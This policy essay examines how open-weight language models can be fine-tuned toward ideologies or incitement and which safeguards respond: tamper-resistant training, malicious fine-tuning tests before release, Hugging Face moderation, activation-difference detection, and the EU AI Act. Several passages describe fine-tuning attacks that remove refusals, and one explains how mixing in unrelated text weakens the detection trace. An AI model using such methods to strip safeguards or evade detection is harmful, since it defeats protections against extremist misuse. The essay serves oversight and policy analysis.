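A developer could limit tamper-resistant training to calls for violence, recruitment to violent groups and help with attacks, rather than trying to cover politics as a whole. Socialists, nationalists and free-marketeers could then still fine-tune the model to their own views. Few honest users would want a model that incites murder, except people who build detectors for such text, and the developer could give them separate access.

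Filtering training data is a promising way to prevent models from giving practical help with attacks, because instructions for making a weapon are the kind of precise knowledge that filtering removed in *Deep Ignorance*. Incitement is different. A model can produce it using only a general ability to write speeches and a basic concept of violence, so the only safeguard is the model's tendency to refuse.

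TAR did worst at preserving refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues built a separate version for this, in which the simulated attacker trained the model on harmful answers and the outer loop taught it to prefer refusing afterwards. After real attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama. The protected model's score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The requests covered many kinds of harm, so the rate for incitement alone could be higher or lower. The researchers used only 100 rounds of the outer loop for this version, compared with 750 for hazardous knowledge, and more might help. But *TamperBench*, which also tests refusals, gives little reason for optimism about the methods available so far.

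A safeguard of this kind would also miss most of what the known cases produced. CopyCop's fabricated corruption stories do not call for violence. In the ISD's test of chatbots, high-risk answers more often agreed with conspiracy theories than urged anyone to act. A movement could use the protected model to write articles and hold patient conversations with recruits, and write the calls to violence by hand. Making incitement harder to automate would still be worthwhile, but it would not protect against extremist persuasion that stops short of incitement.

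### Malicious fine-tuning tests before release

A developer that can't prevent harmful fine-tuning can at least test beforehand what it would achieve, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

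Overall, the resulting models performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology they were at most slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety advisers concluded that even this training did not bring the model to the "High" risk level in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

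The malicious training did not cover ideology or persuasion. OpenAI's framework for severe risks tracked three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues tested only the first two, leaving out self-improvement because the model was far from dangerous in that area. The original framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in its April 2025 revision.

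There is a case for that choice, because a pandemic could kill millions of people, while the persuasive effects measured so far are modest and mostly fade. OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to existing open-weight models, and for partisan articles it would probably have added very little. But the attacker it imagined could easily have afforded the roughly $135,000 that the persuasion data in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would cost, so a test of fine-tuning for persuasion would have fitted OpenAI's assumptions.

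In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. If they were right, no developer of such a model had by then published a test of malicious fine-tuning for ideology or persuasion.

Governments in the United States have not required a test of tamper resistance. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, criticizes developers for measuring safety privately, by standards they set themselves, with no obligation to publish the results. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release, but the classified benchmarks it calls for concern cyber capabilities.

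Before releasing a model, a developer could fine-tune it towards several ideologies, then measure how far its answers move and how well they hold up under counter-argument. To see what the release adds, the developer could run the same test on an older open-weight model, and on the new model with only an instruction instead of fine-tuning. The computing would cost a few dollars. To find out whether the fine-tuned versions also persuade people better, the developer could pay for 2,000 conversations at $2.39 each, or about $4,800.

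## Model hosts, licences and the EU AI Act

Developers can't yet stop other people from fine-tuning an open-weight model, so any control after release depends on the sites that distribute altered models, on licence terms and on the law. Hugging Face, the most important of these sites, blocked GPT-4chan in 2022 only after more than a thousand people had downloaded the model. The site now has more detailed rules.

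### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face's content policy restricts content that promotes discrimination or hate speech. The version that ConductAtlas archived in August 2026 also requires uploaders to take steps, before uploading a model, to reduce the risk that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". Hugging Face can remove the model or close the account, and an uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

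Hugging Face's rule on terror material resulted from action by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety warned the company that Australians were using models from its site to make child abuse images, and the company changed its terms for all account holders. Hugging Face must now enforce those terms whenever it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. A model trained to urge attacks would clearly break the new terms. Read strictly, the terms would also cover uncensored models in general, which write almost anything on request. They would not cover a model trained to argue for closed borders or the abolition of private property.

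Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that Hugging Face acted against uncensored models only when users complained. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion. Others can add evidence there, but anyone who wants a copy can also see the report and download the model before Hugging Face acts.

Enforcement seems weak even where the rules are clearest. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) describes a test by the research group AI Forensics in which seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes without the testers trying to get round any safeguards. Brandstätter's *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026) reported that the European Commission was examining the findings. Moderators would find a language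 model's politics harder to identify than a fake nude, because they would have to question the model at length.

Removal also has a limited effect because people keep copies. 404 Media reported that when Civitai, another host, banned models that imitate real people, its users organised to save them and uploaded thousands to Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. A partisan LoRA add-on is even easier to share because the file is small. Taking a model down mainly keeps it from people who would have come across it by searching.

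### Two counts of altered models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face stores models. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unsafe" and "roleplay", and excluded image generators and other systems that don't write text. The total counts some models more than once, because people often upload compressed or repackaged copies. It must also include some storytelling models that matched "roleplay" but still refuse harmful requests. The search missed any altered model whose uploader used none of the words.

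The models Sokhansanj selected for testing usually behaved as their labels suggested. They complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unmodified models. These included requests for election disinformation. The top 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of downloads, so a host could reduce the supply considerably by acting against a few accounts, at least until others uploaded the same files.

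Lin and colleagues counted uncensored models by tracing how models derived from one another. They began with 1,218 models that they had labelled uncensored and 171 labelled datasets, then mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face derived from one another and from those datasets. Software used these links to extend the labels to other models, so a model descended from an uncensored one and trained on toxic text would probably be labelled uncensored too. This method identified 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 and found that all of them lacked safeguards, which suggests with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3.5% of the 11,598 were mislabelled.

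But their definition was broader than the one used here. It covered any model without proper safeguards, whether someone had removed them or the developer had never added any. The most downloaded model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, was the ordinary base version of Mistral 7B. The two totals overlap and count different things, so they should not be added together.

Neither study counted ideological models. Sokhansanj did not search for political terms, so a model trained on nationalist answers would appear only if its uploader also advertised it as, say, uncensored. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications and 229 open-source ones built with uncensored models, mostly for unrestricted chat, erotic role-play and storytelling, hacking and malicious code. Political propaganda was not among the main uses. As far as anyone knows, few altered models are ideological. But the researchers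 found the web applications in public directories of AI tools, where the operator of a network like CopyCop would be unlikely to advertise.

### Traces of fine-tuning in a model's activations

A host could ask every uploaded model hundreds of political questions, but it would have to guess which subjects to ask about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to narrow the search by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original.

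As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same 10,000 samples of web text and recorded the activations of the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculated

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ of the fine-tuned model − hⱼ of the original),

where hⱼ is the list of activations at that position. Both models read identical text, so the text itself can't explain the difference. What remains after averaging is a constant bias that fine-tuning added, and it turns out to reflect the training data even when the web text has nothing to do with it.

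The researchers examined this bias in two ways. They translated it into words the model associated with it, such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for a model trained to favour cats. They also amplified it while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice began promoting high-growth stocks.

To test whether this helps an investigator, the researchers gave the activation results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 models had learned in training. GPT-5 could put five questions to each model and its original, and it identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. It found most of the specific details for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them. The method also worked when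 the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the earlier base model instead of the chat version it came from. This would help a host, because uploaders often leave out details of a model's origins.

None of the 33 models had an ideology. A thousand partisan answers about immigration would probably leave a similar trace because they share a subject and a tone. But the method reveals what the training text was about, which doesn't always show how the training changed the model. For Music-Right, which moved towards the AfD after training on musical tastes, the method might well have revealed country music and nothing political.

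An uploader can also weaken the trace by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues think the bias is a form of overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about one subject can reduce its errors by always leaning towards that subject. This no longer works when the data includes ordinary text. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact made the trace much fainter. With 40,000 web texts, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the mark for naming only the general topic. Mixing also weakened the false belief, markedly in one small Llama model but much less in two others.

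In Chen and colleagues' experiments, openly partisan training survived this kind of dilution, so a propagandist who knew about the method could probably defeat it at little cost. Most uploaders, however, have no reason to try.

False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose a host checked 700,000 models, the number Lin and colleagues give for Hugging Face in June 2024, and 100 of them were extremist. If the check caught 91% of the extremist models and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would produce 91 correct alarms and about 7,000 false ones. Staff would have to examine nearly 80 flagged models for each extremist one they found. The method is therefore better suited to investigating a model that someone has already reported.

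### The one-third rule in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when someone uploads their own model to a repository, the provider is that person, not the hosting site. The Commission therefore had to decide when fine-tuning someone else's model makes a person the provider of a new one.

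Its answer is that this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it compares the computing used:

computing for the modification > ⅓ × computing for the original model.

Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations to train, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.5 × 10²³. Fine-tuning a model of that size on a thousand partisan answers takes 4.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the threshold is nearly six million times higher. Reaching it would take around 556,000 hours on an A100 and cost about $830,000 at $1.49 an hour.

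In effect, the test is whether fine-tuning processed a third as many tokens as the original training did. The model's size makes no difference, because the number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens. Even the 20 million tokens of documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant one false fact are only 1/250,000 of that.

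The small run is still far below the threshold under the detailed rules. If the person modifying a model cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original training used, the threshold falls to a third of 10²³ operations for most models, which is still about 775,000 times the small run. The European Commission also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public. Having Kimi K3.1 Pro write the thousand answers would take at most 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 40 times as many as the training itself, but the total would still be about 145,000 times too small.

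According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission set the threshold high to spare most people who fine-tune models, so that they can build on existing models without excessive burdens. The threshold makes sense for companies that adapt a model to summarise contracts, but it is nearly useless as a measure of political change, since fine-tuning on 200 economics answers shifted GPT-4.1's politics while leaving its arithmetic intact.

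A lower threshold would achieve little, because the duties have almost nothing to do with a model's views. Anyone who crossed the threshold would have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. They would be exempt from the documentation duty if they released the model under a free and open-source licence and it posed no systemic risk. The summary might still reveal that a chatbot presented as neutral had been trained on party propaganda.

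The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that whether a change is significant depends on the individual case, so a small fine-tuning run that removed a powerful model's safeguards might conceivably count as significant because of the added systemic risk. That would be hard to argue for an 8-billion-parameter model, since the Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ training operations, about 13 times what Llama 3.1 8B took.

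The one-third rule does not appear to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to it in the Digital Omnibus, the July amendment that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, its AI Office prefers to talk to companies first and use its formal powers if that fails.

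### Terrorist content and AI labels

Other laws apply to what people publish, whether or not a machine wrote it. The EU's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, lets national authorities order a hosting service to remove terrorist content within one hour. This includes material that incites terrorist offences, recruits for a terrorist group or gives instructions for making weapons for an attack. A company that persistently ignores such orders can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The regulation exempts material published for education, journalism or research, and controversial opinions expressed in public debate.

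This approach avoids having to judge a model, because a recruitment post is illegal for the same reason whether it came from a fine-tuned Llama, an instructed one or a person. But platforms find much of the terrorist material they remove by matching it against known copies, and terrorism researchers pointed out in 2019 that a model can reword a message every time. The regulation also covers only what reaches the public, so it would do little about a chatbot that encourages one user in private. A file of parameters doesn't fit the definition well either, since it incites nobody until someone runs it. Australia's rules go further on this point, since they led Hugging Face to consider what a model could generate.

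The AI Act also has rules on output. According to Mayer Brown, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI wrote it since 2 August 2026. The Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, so a party newspaper could use a partisan model without a label, but CopyCop's unreviewed articles would need one. John Mark Dougan, in Moscow, is unlikely to add it, but if he doesn't, regulators have a reason to act that doesn't depend on the article's politics. Since 2 December, providers of systems that generate text have also had to mark their output in a form that software can detect, though someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the mark out.

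### Licence terms

Some developers forbid harmful uses in the licence. Meta's terms for Llama prohibit using it to promote terrorism or disinformation. If CopyCop ran on Llama, as Recorded Future believes, it broke those terms, but Meta would have little chance of enforcing them against its operator in Russia. Lin and colleagues identified web applications that used 98 open-source uncensored models, and found that people were breaching the licences of at least a quarter of those models. A propagandist who wants to comply with a licence can choose a model with fewer conditions, such as DeepSeek's R1, whose MIT licence doesn't restrict use.

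Licence terms are more useful to companies that want a reason to refuse business. A host or cloud provider can remove a model for a licence breach without proving that anyone committed a crime.

To qualify for the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, a developer can include only limited restrictions on use in a model's licence. The Commission's guidelines allow specific restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups. That should allow a ban on inciting terrorism, but almost certainly not a ban on nationalist or socialist argument.

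### Lawful partisan models

Most ideological models are legal. A party may train a chatbot on its manifesto and a newspaper may train one on its editorials, just as both may print leaflets. RightWingGPT's output, for example, was mostly ordinary conservative opinion. A government that banned such a model would be restricting political expression because of its viewpoint, and American courts would probably reject the ban, though they have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech.

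Private hosts have more freedom to refuse a model, but they can use that freedom badly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had taken down several models that imitated the Chinese president's voice. In one case, a co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" violated the terms of the underlying software, and that Hugging Face prohibited impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Whatever the reason, a vague rule against political models made it easy to protect one politician from satire but not another. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories, and ConductAtlas points out that the clause sets no criteria, procedure or requirement to notify the uploader.

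A general rule against political slant would also need a definition of neutrality. If hosts removed every model that departed from its developer's settings, they would protect any government censorship built into the original, as tamper-resistant training could. Open weights let Iranian or Russian dissidents retrain a model to discuss subjects it had avoided, as Perplexity did with R1, and then run it where no company can hand over their conversations.

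Research also depends on open weights, because outsiders can't measure activations inside a closed model or test whether its safeguards survive tampering. Most of what researchers know about ideological fine-tuning in small models comes from weights they could download. Hugging Face argues in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that open development spreads power over AI among many people, but concedes that it leaves less control over risk.

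These are strong arguments against banning partisan models, but much weaker ones against rules on incitement or deception. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent, both to what users see and to how others represent them. By that standard, a model openly labelled as socialist is unobjectionable, because people who download it know what they are getting. A partisan model presented as a neutral assistant does not meet that standard, and neither did Yannic Kilcher's bots, whose readers thought they were arguing with people. Hosts could require uploaders to state any political aim of the training. Honest uploaders would only have to add a sentence, and hosts could act against an undeclared slant without deciding which politics are acceptable.

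For the few models that produce extremist material, restricted access is a reasonable compromise. GitHub tolerates terrorist and extremist content in exceptional cases such as academic research, training data and journalism, if it is minimal and clearly in context. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can verify users and still count as open-source, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country. Registration suits a university researcher whose institution can vouch for them, but it would be a serious obstacle for a dissident who can't safely give a name. That is a good reason to confine it to models made to produce extremist material.
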